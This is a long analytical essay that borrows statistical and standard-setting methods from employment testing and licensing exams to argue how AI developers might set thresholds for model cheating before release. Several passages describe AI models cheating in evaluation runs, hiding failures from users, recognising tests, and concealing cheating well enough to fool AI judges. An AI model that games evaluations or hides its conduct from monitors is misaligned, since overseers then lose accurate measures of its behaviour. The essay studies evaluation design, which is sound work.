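Psychologists have long complained that significance tests penalise employers for being large. Jacobs, Murphy and Silva, in *Unintended Consequences of EEO Enforcement Policies*, used simulations to show that it is "worse to be big than to be bad". An employer that selects 30% of 10,000 men and 28% of 10,000 women has a gap of 3.1 standard deviations. One that selects 30% of 100 men and 20% of 100 women has a gap of 1.6, although the difference in its selection rates is five times as large.

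Murphy and Jacobs (2012), in *Using effect size measures to reform the determination of adverse impact*, proposed starting from measures of the size of a gap. One is the standardised difference, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores. Another is the percentage of variance explained, the share of the variation in outcomes associated with group membership.

Other measures are closer to a count of people. OFCCP, the US Labor Department office that reviewed hiring by federal contractors, defined practical significance in guidance archived in 2020 as whether a gap "reflects meaningful harm to the disfavored group". It said that no single measure suits every case. The guidance cited a chapter by the psychologists Fred Oswald, Eric Dunleavy and Amy Shaw, as Ruland, in *Department of Labor Relies on SIOP Members for Adverse Impact Guidance*, reports. The main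 measures are:

- **Shortfall:** how many more people from the disadvantaged group the employer would have selected if both groups had the same rate.
- **Odds ratio:** one group's odds of selection (the number selected divided by the number rejected) divided by the other group's odds.
- **Flipping outcomes:** how many selections would have to move from one group to the other before the gap reversed.

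| Case | Shortfall | Odds ratio | Outcomes to flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% v. 20%, 10 in each group | 0.5 | 1.7 | 1 |
| 30% v. 20%, 100 in each group | 5 | 1.7 | 6 |
| 30% v. 20%, 1,000 in each group | 50 | 1.7 | 51 |
| Boston drug test | 31 | 4.8 | 32 |

The shortfall and the flipping test are good at identifying results that depend on one or two people. According to DCI Consulting's *Adverse Impact Analyses in Bazile V. City of Houston*, experts offered both in a 2012 case about promotions in Houston, including a rule that ignores any shortfall below one, but the judge seems to have given them little weight. In large samples, both measures grow with the number of applicants, as z does.

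The odds ratio doesn't depend on sample size, and choosing to compare passes or failures only inverts it. Boston's ratio is 4.8 one way and 1/4.8 the other. When a behaviour is rare, the odds ratio is nearly the same as the ratio of the two behaviour rates, so a developer still needs an absolute level as well.

The measures can also contradict each other. In Boston the odds ratio was very large, yet race explained less than half of 1% of the variation in test results, because almost everyone passed. A court that required a minimum level of explained variance would have dismissed the case. This disagreement supports the court's complaint that practical significance has no agreed meaning. The complaint applies less to an AI developer, who can choose one measure for one product and publish it before testing begins, whereas judges have to apply a measure afterwards to employers who never agreed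 to it.

### Too few runs and too many

Suppose one model cheats in 0.8% of runs and another in 4%. With 125 runs each, the counts are one and five. The z-statistic for the difference is about 1.7, and Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 21%, so a developer could not rule out luck. With 1,000 runs each, the counts are eight and 40, z is 4.7, and luck is a very unlikely explanation.

Now suppose the rates are 0.80% and 0.82%, with ten million runs each. Here z is about 5, stronger statistical evidence than in the previous comparison, but the difference is only one extra case of cheating in every 5,000 runs. Few developers would delay a release over that difference if the cheating were a shortcut that wastes a user's time. They might if it were an act that could kill someone, as the Boston court's comparison of side effects with deaths suggests.

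This problem already arises in much smaller tests. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) tested whether language models can report on their own internal computation, using more than 11,000 paired trials. It notes that with that many trials, an effect far too small to matter would still differ significantly from chance.

### Why "no significant difference" proves little

The usual null hypothesis suits a lawsuit, where the court assumes equal treatment until the evidence makes that hard to believe. A developer who uses the same test for a release starts by assuming that the new model is no worse than the old one. The easiest way to avoid finding evidence against that assumption is to run a small test. *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, a 2026 paper on models made smaller to reduce running costs, makes the same point: "Detection is not certification".

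*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) shows how often this mistake can lead a developer to release a harmful update. Suppose an update lowers a model's score by 0.20, the developer can tolerate a drop of only 0.05, and the standard error is 0.10. A developer who releases the update unless the test detects excessive harm will release it 56% of the time. One who releases it only if the test shows that the drop is tolerable will do so less than 0.1% of the time. With a quarter of the data, the standard error doubles. The first developer's chance of releasing the update rises to 81%, while the second's stays below 1%.

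The gap widened when Zhang, Wu and Qian simulated a test with 32 task categories. The simulated update was slightly worse than the tolerance allowed in one category and improved performance in the rest. The first rule released it in 99.7% of trials and the second in 2.6%. The first rule becomes more lenient as categories are added, because analysts demand stronger evidence of harm in each one to avoid false alarms, which makes real harm harder to detect. The second rule needs no such adjustment because it requires a pass in every category.

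### Making the developer show that the rate is low

The second rule is a non-inferiority test, a method common in medicine. The null hypothesis is that the new model is unacceptably worse, and the developer has to produce enough evidence to reject it. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) gives the exact condition for comparing two methods. The analyst first fixes a margin, which is the largest difference that does not matter in practice. The new method is non-inferior if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for how much worse it is lies below the margin. (A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value 95% of the time.)

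Equivalence testing is stricter than non-inferiority testing because the entire 90% interval for the difference must lie between minus the margin and plus the margin. A developer has no reason to reject a model for cheating less than expected, so non-inferiority is the better test for a release. Equivalence testing suits claims that two ways of running an evaluation give the same result.

The same logic works for a fixed limit on a behaviour rate. The developer assumes that the true rate is at or above the limit and releases the model only if the whole confidence interval is below it. Here is how a model with an observed cheating rate of 0.8% would fare against a limit of 2%, if every run were independent:

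| Runs | Runs with cheating | 95% confidence interval | Shown to be below 2%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 1 | 0.02% to 4.4% | No |
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.3% to 1.6% | Yes |
| 10,000 | 80 | 0.6% to 1.0% | Yes |

A small test now counts against the developer, which gives them a reason to collect more data. Claude Opus 5.5 would fail a 5% limit on Gray Swan's test because its interval reaches 7.8%, even though its observed rate was 4.1%.

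Requiring statistical significance produces more false fails. A model with a true rate of 0.8% needs about 850 independent runs for an 80% chance of passing a 2% limit, and about 18,000 for a 1% limit. When Zhang, Wu and Qian tried their procedure on real models that recognise handwritten digits, they had too little data to certify a new model, so they kept the old one every time, even in one experiment where the updates had improved average accuracy.

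Retesting weakens the guarantee. Zhang, Wu and Qian simulated a developer who tests 100 harmful candidates on the same data and releases any that passes. A harmful model got through in 97.5% of trials without a correction for the number of attempts, and in 3.0% with one. A developer who retrains a failed model therefore needs either fresh test data or a plan made in advance that accounts for repeated attempts.

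### Choosing the margin

Someone still has to decide how much worse is acceptable, and medical precedents offer little guidance. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) compares its own margin with those of large clinical trials. One trial tested lower doses and shorter courses of an antibiotic in children with pneumonia. Its margin was 8 percentage points on the share of children who needed further treatment. The observed difference was 0.1 points, with an interval from −3.8 to +3.9, so the reduced treatment passed because the whole interval was below 8. With the same margin for cheating, a developer could accept a model that cheats in 8% of runs as a replacement for one that cheats in 0.8%.

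*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) used a much tighter margin. The study measured how safety scores change when developers add scaffolding, the software that lets a model work through a task in steps. It chose 2 percentage points as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a deployment decision. One kind of scaffolding had a statistically significant effect that was still small enough to count as equivalent. On individual benchmarks, only four of 12 comparisons met the standard for equivalence.

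Even a 2-point margin can be too wide for rare outcomes. In Boston, the rates of positive drug tests for Black and white officers differed by 1.0 point, with a 90% interval of about 0.7 to 1.3 if the tests were independent. By the 2-point standard, the drug test treated the two groups equivalently. A margin for rare behaviour has to be small relative to the rate itself, so testing against it takes a large sample.

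A margin measured from the previous model has two further weaknesses. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, observe that developers often argue that a system is "no worse than baseline" when nobody formally certified the baseline. Without a fixed limit, small increases can also accumulate. If each release may be one point worse than the last, five releases could add five points to the cheating rate without failing a test.

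A developer can also report results without choosing a margin. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* gives the tightest margin its data support, so readers can compare it with their own limits. A regulator and a developer with different limits could then use the same evaluation, although each would still need to set a limit to make a decision.

### Error bars and repeated prompts

All of these methods depend on accurate confidence intervals. The textbook 95% interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, tested it on simulated evaluations where they knew the true rate. With 100 questions, the interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and less often on smaller tests. When a model fails none of the questions, the interval has zero width, which wrongly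 implies that the result is certain.

Low behaviour rates make the problem worse. If a model cheats in one of 125 runs, the textbook formula gives an interval from −0.8% to 2.4%. A negative rate is impossible, and the upper end would meet a 3% limit, while the exact interval reaches 4.4% and would not. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, a formula designed for proportions, or a simple Bayesian interval. Standard software calculates both, so developers have little excuse for using the textbook formula on a small test.

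Repeated runs of the same prompt are harder to deal with because they are not independent. Whatever makes the prompt tempting or not to the model affects every run. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains that counting each run separately is an easy mistake to miss because it leaves the estimated rate unchanged and only makes the interval too narrow. *Stateful CARS* (2026) gives an example from agents, with 90 paired runs that covered only 15 tasks. Two variants of one configuration changed the agents' average score by the same amount in opposite directions.

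Boston's police department raised the same objection in court. It had tested many of the same officers every year, so 4,222 tests did not mean 4,222 independent results. The judges dismissed the argument because the department had offered only a sentence in an expert's footnote and no estimate of the effect. A rough calculation suggests that it would not have saved the department. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the standard correction, called the design effect:

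*design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)*

Here n is the number of results from each person or prompt, and ρ measures how alike those results are, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. Dividing the total number of results by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent results, and dividing z by the square root of the design effect gives the corrected z. In the extreme case where every officer took all eight tests and got the same result on each, the design effect is 8, and z falls from 7.14 standard deviations to 2.5, which is still significant.

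AI evaluations have less room for error. Suppose a developer runs each of two models 1,000 times, with 40 runs in each of 25 scenarios, and finds cheating rates of 0.8% and 4%. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 4.9 and z falls from 4.7 to 2.1. If ρ is 0.2, z falls to 1.6 and the difference is no longer significant. Comparing the models scenario by scenario would recover some of the lost precision. A high ρ is likely when a model does most of its cheating in a few scenarios, as peralice found with Fable 5.2.

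The usual remedy is to calculate the uncertainty from whole scenarios instead of individual runs. The software library *evalci* (2026) does this by repeatedly drawing random sets of scenarios, each with all its runs, and measuring how much the result changes. But *GYROval* cites a standard minimum of about 50 groups for such corrections to be reliable, and Gray Swan's test has only half that many scenarios.

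Running the same scenarios more times cannot make up for having too few scenarios. With 25 scenarios and a ρ of 0.1, even a million runs of each would give no more information than 250 independent runs. If a model cheated in 0.8% of runs, the interval would still reach about 2.9%, so the developer would need to write more scenarios to show that the model met a 2% limit.

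## The case for tying the threshold to later conduct

With enough scenarios, a developer can show that a model cheats in fewer than 2% of test runs. That doesn't justify setting the limit at 2% rather than 1% or 5%. Personnel psychology has long justified cut scores by looking at how people perform once they start work. On this view, an employer can justify a cut score only if people who score just above it do better on the job than people who score just below it. If both groups do equally well, the employer has no reason to turn the second group away. A federal appeals court asked for a similar link between cut score and job performance in *Lanning v. SEPTA*, a dispute over a running test for transit police.

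### Following people from test to job

Carretta and Ree (2000), in *Pilot Selection Methods*, describe predictive and concurrent studies. A predictive study works best when the employer hires without using the scores:

1. Choose a test and a criterion, using the job analysis.
2. Test a large group of applicants.
3. Hire without looking at the scores, so that some low scorers also get the job.
4. Wait three, six or twelve months, or until training ends.
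5. Measure everyone's performance, using raters who have not seen the scores.
6. Compare the scores with the performance.

The third step is expensive because more of the new hires will fail. Estimates from the late 1980s put the US Air Force's cost for each failed pilot trainee at $50,000 to $80,000. The Army Air Forces accepted the expense of more failures during the Second World War, when, according to the National Research Council, they sent 1,311 applicants into pilot training regardless of aptitude. Just over 70% failed. Everyone in the lowest of nine score bands failed, compared with 24% in the highest.

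In a concurrent study, the employer tests its current employees and measures their performance at the same time. This avoids the wait and the deliberate hiring of low scorers, so it is much more common. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) estimate that about 80% of the studies in the field's main research summaries are concurrent. But current employees may try less hard on the test than applicants would, and they have less reason to fake their answers. The sample also leaves out everyone the employer rejected or has since dismissed.

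### Reading a cut score off the results

Once an employer has scores and performance for the same people, it can fit a regression line, which gives the average performance at each score. Suppose supervisors rate employees from 1 to 5 and the line is:

*predicted rating = 1.0 + 0.03 × test score*

Suppose the job requires a rating of 3.1, which the line reaches at a score of 70. The line is an average, so about half the people who score exactly 70 will be rated below 3.1. If ratings typically vary by 0.5 around the line and the employer wants 80% of people at the cut score to reach 3.1, the cut score has to be 84.

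An expectancy chart is easier to read because it gives the share of people in each score band who succeed. In this invented example, an employer hired 1,000 people without looking at their scores and checked a year later who met the job's standard.

| Score | People | Succeeded | Success rate in this band | Success rate in this band and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100 | 100 | 86 | 86% | 86% |
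| 80–89 | 200 | 152 | 76% | 79% |
| 70–79 | 300 | 195 | 65% | 72% |
| 60–69 | 250 | 120 | 48% | 65% |
| Below 60 | 150 | 47 | 31% | 60% |

Suppose training is so expensive that hiring someone is worthwhile only if they have at least a 60% chance of success. The cut score should then be 70, because people in the 70–79 band succeed 65% of the time and those in the band below succeed only 48% of the time. An employer that used the last column might choose 60, since 65% of everyone above that line succeeds, and could even hire everyone and still reach 60%. But high scorers raise that average, and the 250 people just above the line fail more often than they succeed.

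A correlation doesn't show how often people at each score level succeed. Allred (1991), in *Alternatives to the Validity Coefficient for Reporting the Test-Criterion Relationship*, constructed two sets of data for 1,000 people, each with a correlation of 0.65 between test and performance. Everyone in the top four of ten score bands succeeded in the first set, but many people in the top bands failed in the second. An employer that could not tolerate failures could set a safe cut score on the first test but not on the second.

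The drawback of an expectancy chart is that it divides the sample into small groups. Cucina, Berger and Busciglio (2017), in *Communicating Criterion-Related Validity Using Expectancy Charts*, simulated 10,000 studies of 151 employees each and split each sample into five bands. The true share of superior performers rose steadily from 10.8% in the lowest band to 31.2% in the highest, yet in 87% of the simulated charts the share fell at least once from one band to the next higher one. In one chart, people in the lowest band did better than those in the band above.

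Their solution is to calculate the chart from the correlation, assuming that scores and performance both follow bell curves and have a straight-line relationship. The dips disappear, but the success rate at the cut score now comes from those assumptions rather than from people who scored near it. The method would also produce the same chart for both of Allred's tests. An employer with a small sample therefore has to choose between noisy data near the cut score and a modeled estimate of the success rate there.

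### Correcting for missing people and unreliable ratings

Most employers can follow up only the people they hired, whose scores usually cover a narrower range than those of all applicants. This problem, called range restriction, makes the correlation between test scores and job performance look weaker than it is among all applicants. *Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance* (Dunbar and Linn, 1991) illustrates this with 5,000 simulated people. The correlation was 0.60 for the whole group but only 0.40 among the top half of test scorers.

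The standard correction, for an employer that selects on the test alone, is:

*R = rU ÷ √(1 − r² + r²U²)*

Here r is the correlation among the people hired, R is the estimate for all applicants, and U is the standard deviation of applicants' scores divided by that of the people hired. In Dunbar and Linn's example, the formula brought the estimate back up to 0.58.

Range restriction can make a good test look nearly worthless. Carretta and Ree describe a group of 1,036 wartime pilot applicants whom the Army admitted regardless of their scores. A composite of five aptitude tests correlated 0.64 with training results. Among the 136 men who would have met the strict standards then in use, the correlation was 0.18. The correlation for one test of physical coordination fell from 0.40 to −0.03.

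The effect can even reverse the ranking of two tests. In another of Dunbar and Linn's examples, the true correlations are 0.50 for one test and 0.45 for the other. If the employer uses the better test to hire the top 30%, that test looks worse as a result, with a correlation of 0.29 among those hired, compared with 0.33 for the other test.

The other standard correction is for random error in the criterion. Two supervisors often rate the same employee differently, which lowers the correlation between test scores and ratings. Researchers correct for this by dividing the correlation by the square root of the criterion's reliability, which for ratings means how well independent raters agree. A correlation of 0.25 becomes 0.32 if the reliability is 0.60, and 0.37 if it is 0.46, the average that Sackett and colleagues cite for managers.

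Less reliable ratings produce a larger correction, so Sackett and colleagues advise using the higher reliability estimate when in doubt. Collecting more data is better still. In a study of supermarket cashiers, scanning speed had a reliability of 0.80 for one week and 0.95 for four weeks combined.

These corrections affect what an employer expects from its cut score. In the simulation by Cucina and colleagues, 30% of people in the top fifth on the test were also in the top fifth in job performance. After both corrections, the estimate rose to 46%. If a correction is too large, the employer will expect more successful hires than it gets.

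### The dispute over cognitive ability tests

For more than two decades, the field's most cited estimates came from a 1998 summary by the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. They put the corrected correlation between cognitive ability tests and job performance at 0.51, which made such tests an obvious choice as the main basis for hiring.

In 2022, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that the usual correction for range restriction was often far too large. Researchers had mostly calculated it from predictive studies, in which employers may have used the test to hire, and then applied it to concurrent studies, in which employers had hired on some other basis. Hiring on the test itself narrows the spread of scores much more. If an employer hires the top half of applicants that way, the spread among employees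 is 60% of the spread among applicants, compared with 92% if it hires the top half on a measure that correlates 0.50 with the test.

The 0.51 estimate came from Hunter's 1983 analysis of studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery, a US government test. Hunter had no data on applicants, so he pooled employees across jobs as a substitute. He estimated that the spread of test scores within a typical job was 67% of the spread among applicants. Sackett and colleagues consider this implausible, because it would require nearly every employer to have hired selectively on a very similar test. In a later set of 264 comparable studies, the figure was 94%.

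Their revised estimate for cognitive ability is 0.31. The estimate for work samples (tests in which applicants perform part of the job) fell by about as much. Structured interviews, in which every applicant answers set questions, had the highest estimate at 0.42, but results vary widely between settings, with an 80% range from 0.18 to 0.66. The team's 2023 article also reports a separate analysis of 113 studies from this century, which found a correlation of only 0.23 for cognitive ability.

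Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, defend the older correction. They think the national workforce was a reasonable comparison group because the government used the battery to guide jobseekers towards any kind of work. They also cite research in which the uncorrected correlations were almost the same in predictive and concurrent studies (0.23 and 0.21), which suggests that range restriction was similar in both, but it could have been small in both. The career guidance argument also hardly applies to an employer whose applicants have all chosen the same job. Cucina and Hayes accept that validity may be lower in that setting if supervisors' ratings are the criterion.

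Their argument about the criterion is better. In older studies, ability correlated 0.49 with hands-on tests of job performance and 0.27 with supervisors' ratings. Neither figure is corrected for range restriction, so the dispute over that correction cannot explain the gap. Sackett and colleagues reply that a soldier repairing a radio in front of an examiner is showing maximum performance, not ordinary performance over months. Cucina and Hayes doubt that the distinction is so clear, since researchers often tell participants that the results won't affect them. Part of the disagreement over 0.51 and 0.31 is therefore about what counts as doing the job well.

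How well ability predicts performance may also have changed over time. Steel and Fariborzi (2024) analysed 649 correlations from four periods in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*. At the extremes, ability explained 42.3% of the variation in performance in the older data (a correlation of about 0.65) and 2.6% in recent data (about 0.16). They attribute the fall to rising education, because employers now screen for degrees and the remaining applicants are more alike. They also found that range restriction now needs only a minimal correction in about 75% of cases. This supports small corrections for new studies, but also means that high estimates from decades ago could have been right at the time. Psychologists were still debating the tests in 2025, when *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025) argued for their continued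 use.

### What a lower correlation does to a decision

Suppose half of an employer's applicants would succeed and half pass the test. If scores and performance follow bell curves, the success rate among those who pass is:

*0.5 + arcsin(r) ÷ π*

At a correlation of 0.51, 67% of those who pass will succeed. At 0.31, 60% will, compared with 50% if the employer picked at random. An employer who hires 500 of 1,000 applicants will therefore have 35 more false passes than it expected if the correlation is 0.31 rather than 0.51.

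The Taylor-Russell tables, which two psychologists published in 1939, extend this calculation to other cases. An employer looks up the correlation, the share of applicants it will hire and the base rate, and finds the share of its hires who should succeed. Here are three cases, calculated in the same way:

| Would succeed without a test | Share who pass | Success rate among those who pass, r = 0.31 | Success rate among those who pass, r = 0.51 |
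|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 67% |
| 50% | 20% | 67% | 79% |
| 90% | 50% | 94% | 97% |

An employer can make up for a weaker test by being more selective. If it passes only 20% of applicants at a correlation of 0.31, it gets the 67% success rate it once expected from passing half, but false fails rise from 200 to about 365 in every 1,000 applicants. In the last row, the revision raises the expected failure rate among those who pass from 3.1% to 5.7%. When failures are rare, an employer that overestimates the correlation can underestimate failures among those who pass by almost half.

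The Taylor-Russell tables have the same weakness as the last column of the expectancy chart, because they average over everyone who passes. In the first case, a person who scores exactly at the cut score has a 50% chance of success at either correlation. If the employer wants someone at the cut score to have a 60% chance, it can pass the top third of applicants at a correlation of 0.51, but only the top 22% at 0.31.

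The view is also hard to apply literally. With a correlation of 0.31 and a cut score at the midpoint, people a tenth of a standard deviation above the cut score succeed 51.3% of the time, and people the same distance below it succeed 48.7% of the time. An employer would need about 5,800 people at each of those two scores for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A more workable requirement is that performance rises with scores near the cut score, and that people at the cut score have the lowest chance of success the employer can accept.

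### When the criterion is wrong

All of this assumes that the criterion measures what the employer cares about. The National Research Council's *Evaluating the Quality of Performance Measures* (1991) puts the quality of the criterion ahead of the strength of the correlation when judging a validity study.

Outside the military, the most common criterion is a supervisor's rating. Supervisors tend to give an employee similar marks on unrelated qualities, to mark too generously, and to rate everyone much the same. Psychologists spent decades designing better rating forms and training raters, but the National Research Council found no dramatic or consistent gain in accuracy.

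The choice of criterion can greatly change the result. Cucina and Hayes cite a large US Army study in which ability correlated at 0.15 with ratings by supervisors and peers, and at 0.65 with a measure of general soldiering proficiency. Part of that gap may arise because the proficiency measure included job knowledge tests, which resemble ability tests.

The wartime pilot tests predicted training results well but combat performance much less well. A Navy team under Captain John Jenkins asked 2,872 experienced combat pilots to name two men they would gladly fly with and two they would not. None of the tests predicted these choices "to any marked degree". Range restriction probably explains some of this, since selection and training had already removed most weak candidates. Even so, the military had chosen its pilots with tests that it could link to success in training but not in combat.

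### What the view asks of AI evaluators

An AI developer would first have to specify its criterion. For a coding agent, this might be the share of real sessions in which the agent hides a failure from the user. A score on another benchmark, like the pilots' training results, would be easy to collect but only an indirect measure of what matters. Integrity tests, which employers use to predict theft and other misconduct, are a closer parallel to a cheating evaluation than ability tests are.

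The developer would then follow released models and compare their conduct with their test results. Without this comparison, it cannot tell whether a 4% cheating rate in testing means 1% or 8% in use. Suppose past models cheated in real sessions at 0.3 times their rate in testing, and the developer can tolerate cheating in 1.2% of real sessions. The threshold in testing should then be 1.2% divided by 0.3, or 4%. Claude Fable 5.2, at 4.1% on Gray Swan's test, would narrowly fail.

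Developers would probably need AI judges to read that many sessions, and the judges will make mistakes. Developers could have two judges mark the same sessions to detect random errors, then correct for them as psychologists do. This would miss errors the judges share. If an agent conceals its cheating well enough to fool both judges, they will agree and the measured rate will be too low.

Any follow-up study would need repeating. Cascio and Aguinis (2005) report in *Test Development and Use* that test scores generally predict performance less well as time passes. For AI models, the relationship between scores and later conduct could also change with each release, particularly if newer models are better at recognising tests.

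Developers also need evidence near the threshold, because a high correlation across all models could be misleading. The models on Gray Swan's tracker cheat in 0.8% to more than 50% of runs. If the worst of them also cheated most in real use, the correlation would be high even if the test could not distinguish a model at 3% from one at 5%. A developer defending a 4% limit would need to show that models slightly above it behave worse in use than models slightly below it. Few companies have enough models for that, so they would have to pool their data or include older versions.

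AI evaluation also has range restriction, because only released models produce deployment data. A developer that enforces a 4% limit never learns how a model at 6% would have behaved, so it cannot count its false fails. Among the models it releases, test results may have little relation to later conduct, as with the 136 pilots, so the developer could wrongly conclude that the test is useless.

The Army solved this by admitting everyone, but a developer cannot responsibly give millions of people a model it expects to misbehave. It could instead study models released before the limit existed, or let a small group of closely monitored users try a model that narrowly failed. OpenAI's deployment simulation is another attempt to get evidence before release.

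Developers have one advantage over most employers because they can keep the test results of every model they withhold. They can therefore calculate the spread of scores before and after selection, which the correction formula requires. But the formula also assumes that the relationship between scores and later conduct among released models continues in a straight line beyond the threshold, where developers have no deployment data to check it.

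## The case for expert judgement and the costs of error

Suppose a developer has tracked its released models and knows that a model that cheats in 4% of test runs will cheat in 1.2% of real sessions. The developer still has to decide whether 1.2% is acceptable, and more data on the model's conduct won't settle that. Specialists in educational and licensing exams have faced the same problem for decades. Many of them regard the pass-fail line as a value judgement that qualified people should make openly and by a sound procedure. In *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, Zieky and Perie say that there is no "true" cut score that even a perfect panel could find.

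Changing a threshold can have large effects even if nobody's condition changes. In June 1998 the US National Institutes of Health lowered the body mass index at which an adult counts as overweight from 28 to 25, which reclassified 29 million Americans as overweight. Michael Kane, a specialist in educational measurement, uses this example in The Bar Examiner (2002), a magazine about the licensing exams for American lawyers. Research had linked higher weights to disease, but somebody still had to decide how much extra risk was too much.

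Kane distinguishes the performance standard, which describes in words how good is good enough, from the passing score, the test score that represents that standard. Follow-up data can show whether people above the passing score meet the standard, but not whether the standard is right.

In 1978 the education researcher Gene Glass argued that all such standards are arbitrary. Critics replied that a standard can depend on judgement without being capricious. Kane thinks that whether a standard is arbitrary depends on the job. If workers regularly lift 50 pounds, a test that requires applicants to lift 50 pounds isn't arbitrary. The pass mark in high school mathematics is much harder to defend, because future engineers take the same exam as people who will only ever need arithmetic. By the same reasoning, a developer could more easily defend a limit on how often a coding agent deletes other people's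 files than a limit on "misbehaviour" by a chatbot that people use for many different tasks.

### Turning judgement into a cut score

The Angoff method, which dates from 1971, is a widely used procedure for setting cut scores. Judges who know the work first agree on a description of the borderline candidate, the weakest person who still deserves to pass. Each judge then estimates that person's chance of answering each question correctly. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, give the formula for the cut score, which is the sum of the judges' average estimates:

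*C = p̄₁ + p̄₂ + … + p̄ₙ*

Here p̄₁ is the average estimate for question 1, and n is the number of questions. An invented panel of three judges might rate a four-question test like this:

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Question 2 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Question 3 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Question 4 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
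| Total | 2.40 | 2.00 | 2.65 | 2.35 |

The cut score is 2.35 out of 4. Candidates earn whole marks, so they need three correct answers to pass. If Judge B had worked alone, two would have been enough.

Real panels are larger and take longer. Zieky and Perie recommend 10 to 15 judges, who practise on sample questions first. The judges commonly make estimates without any data, discuss them, see how real test takers performed, and then estimate again. Zieky and Perie defend showing judges this data against the objection that it contaminates their judgement. They argue that every standard depends on what people can do, since nobody would require a three-minute mile to pass physical education.

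The panel's result is provisional. The officials in charge of the exam may raise or lower it, for instance because they would rather pass a marginal student than fail one. This separates the estimate of what a borderline candidate can do from the choice of which error to avoid, and makes a named official responsible for that choice.

The weakness of the Angoff method is that the judges have to predict the answers of someone who doesn't exist. In the contrasting-groups method they assess real people instead. For a hiring test, supervisors who haven't seen the scores could sort current employees into those who are ready for the job and those who are not. Here is an invented result for 200 employees:

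| Score | Ready | Not ready | Share ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–89 | 36 | 4 | 90% |
| 70–79 | 42 | 18 | 70% |
| 60–69 | 24 | 36 | 40% |
| 50–59 | 6 | 34 | 15% |

The usual cut score is the point at which a person is as likely to be ready as not, here about 70. An employer more worried about false passes could require an 80% chance of readiness and set the cut score at 80. The table resembles an expectancy chart, but it uses the supervisors' opinion instead of later performance. The employer therefore gets an answer in weeks rather than a year, but that answer has all the known faults of supervisors' ratings.

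### How far panels disagree

Different panels will set different cut scores, which Zieky and Perie consider unavoidable. On a 100-question test with the same pattern of estimates, the three invented judges would set cut scores of about 60, 50 and 66. The standard error of their average is 4.7 points, and it would be 2.1 with 15 judges who varied as much. *Insights into the Angoff method*, a simulation study, recommends about 30 judges for a test with 10 items and at least 15 for a test with 80 or more. A larger panel makes the result depend less on which judges were chosen, but it doesn't correct a mistake that all the judges share.

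Practice and discussion seem to reduce disagreement. *Using the Angoff method to set a standard on mock exams* describes a panel for the Korean nursing exam. In the first round on the first mock exam, the judges' estimates had a standard deviation of more than 20 points on 36 questions. After the first rating of the second mock exam, only three questions had a standard deviation that high. Kim, Kang and Park (2022), in *Possibility of independent use of the yes/no Angoff and Hofstee methods*, report that 14 panelists spent 800 minutes on the Korean medical licensing exam and converged on a cut score of 198 points over five rounds.

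The panelists' figures may have converged because they came to understand the borderline doctor better or because they deferred to their most confident colleague, and the final figures would look the same either way. A second panel working separately would be a better check than convergence. The choice of method also matters. *Standard setting* compared a version of the Angoff method with a pass mark based on the whole group's performance, and found that the proportion of candidates who passed varied considerably.

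A cut score has no correct answer to be compared with, so Kane (1994), in *Validating the Performance Standards Associated with Passing Scores*, proposes checking the reasoning behind it. That reasoning depends on two assumptions, first that people above the score are likely to meet the performance standard and people below it are not, and second that the standard is reasonable for the decision at hand. Kane would test both by asking whether the procedure suited the purpose, whether the results were consistent with each other, and whether they agree with outside evidence. *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* (2026) likewise bases the credibility of a cutoff on the rigour of the process and the evidence for it.

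Zieky and Perie advise officials to review the consequences after the first round of testing, checking whether failure rates are far from what they expected and whether the benefits outweigh the harm. They also recommend keeping records good enough for a stranger to reconstruct and defend every step years later.

A sound procedure can still produce a bad threshold, particularly if the wrong people carry it out. A panel of a developer's own staff could follow every step and still set a threshold that the developer's next model would meet. Zieky and Perie want judges who represent everyone with a stake in the result. For an AI release, that would include users and some of the bystanders who would be harmed by a false pass.

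### The borderline acceptable model

A panel could apply the Angoff method to an AI evaluation with little change. For each scenario, the judges would estimate how often a borderline acceptable model would cheat, and the average over all scenarios would be the highest rate that passes. On a test with 25 scenarios, like Gray Swan's, the threshold would be 2.4% if the judges estimated 0.5% for 20 ordinary scenarios and 10% for five very tempting ones. If they estimated 20% for the tempting ones instead, the threshold would be 4.4%, and Claude Fable 5.2's score of 4.1% would change from a fail to a pass.

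The judges would have trouble picturing this model. Nursing examiners can draw on years of work with nurses who were only just good enough, but nobody has comparable experience of AI models, and developers haven't agreed on which past models were only just acceptable. The judges could picture a human worker instead. Peh and colleagues test how well people work with AI, and they define a serious failure by reference to a competent person working without it. But an employer who tolerates a worker cutting a corner once in 1,000 tasks might not accept the same rate from software that does a million tasks a day.

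Judges probably cannot estimate rates far below one in a hundred. Someone who reviews 1,000 sessions a year will wait ten years, on average, to see a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 sessions. That person has no experience to help them distinguish a rate of one in 10,000 from one in 100,000.
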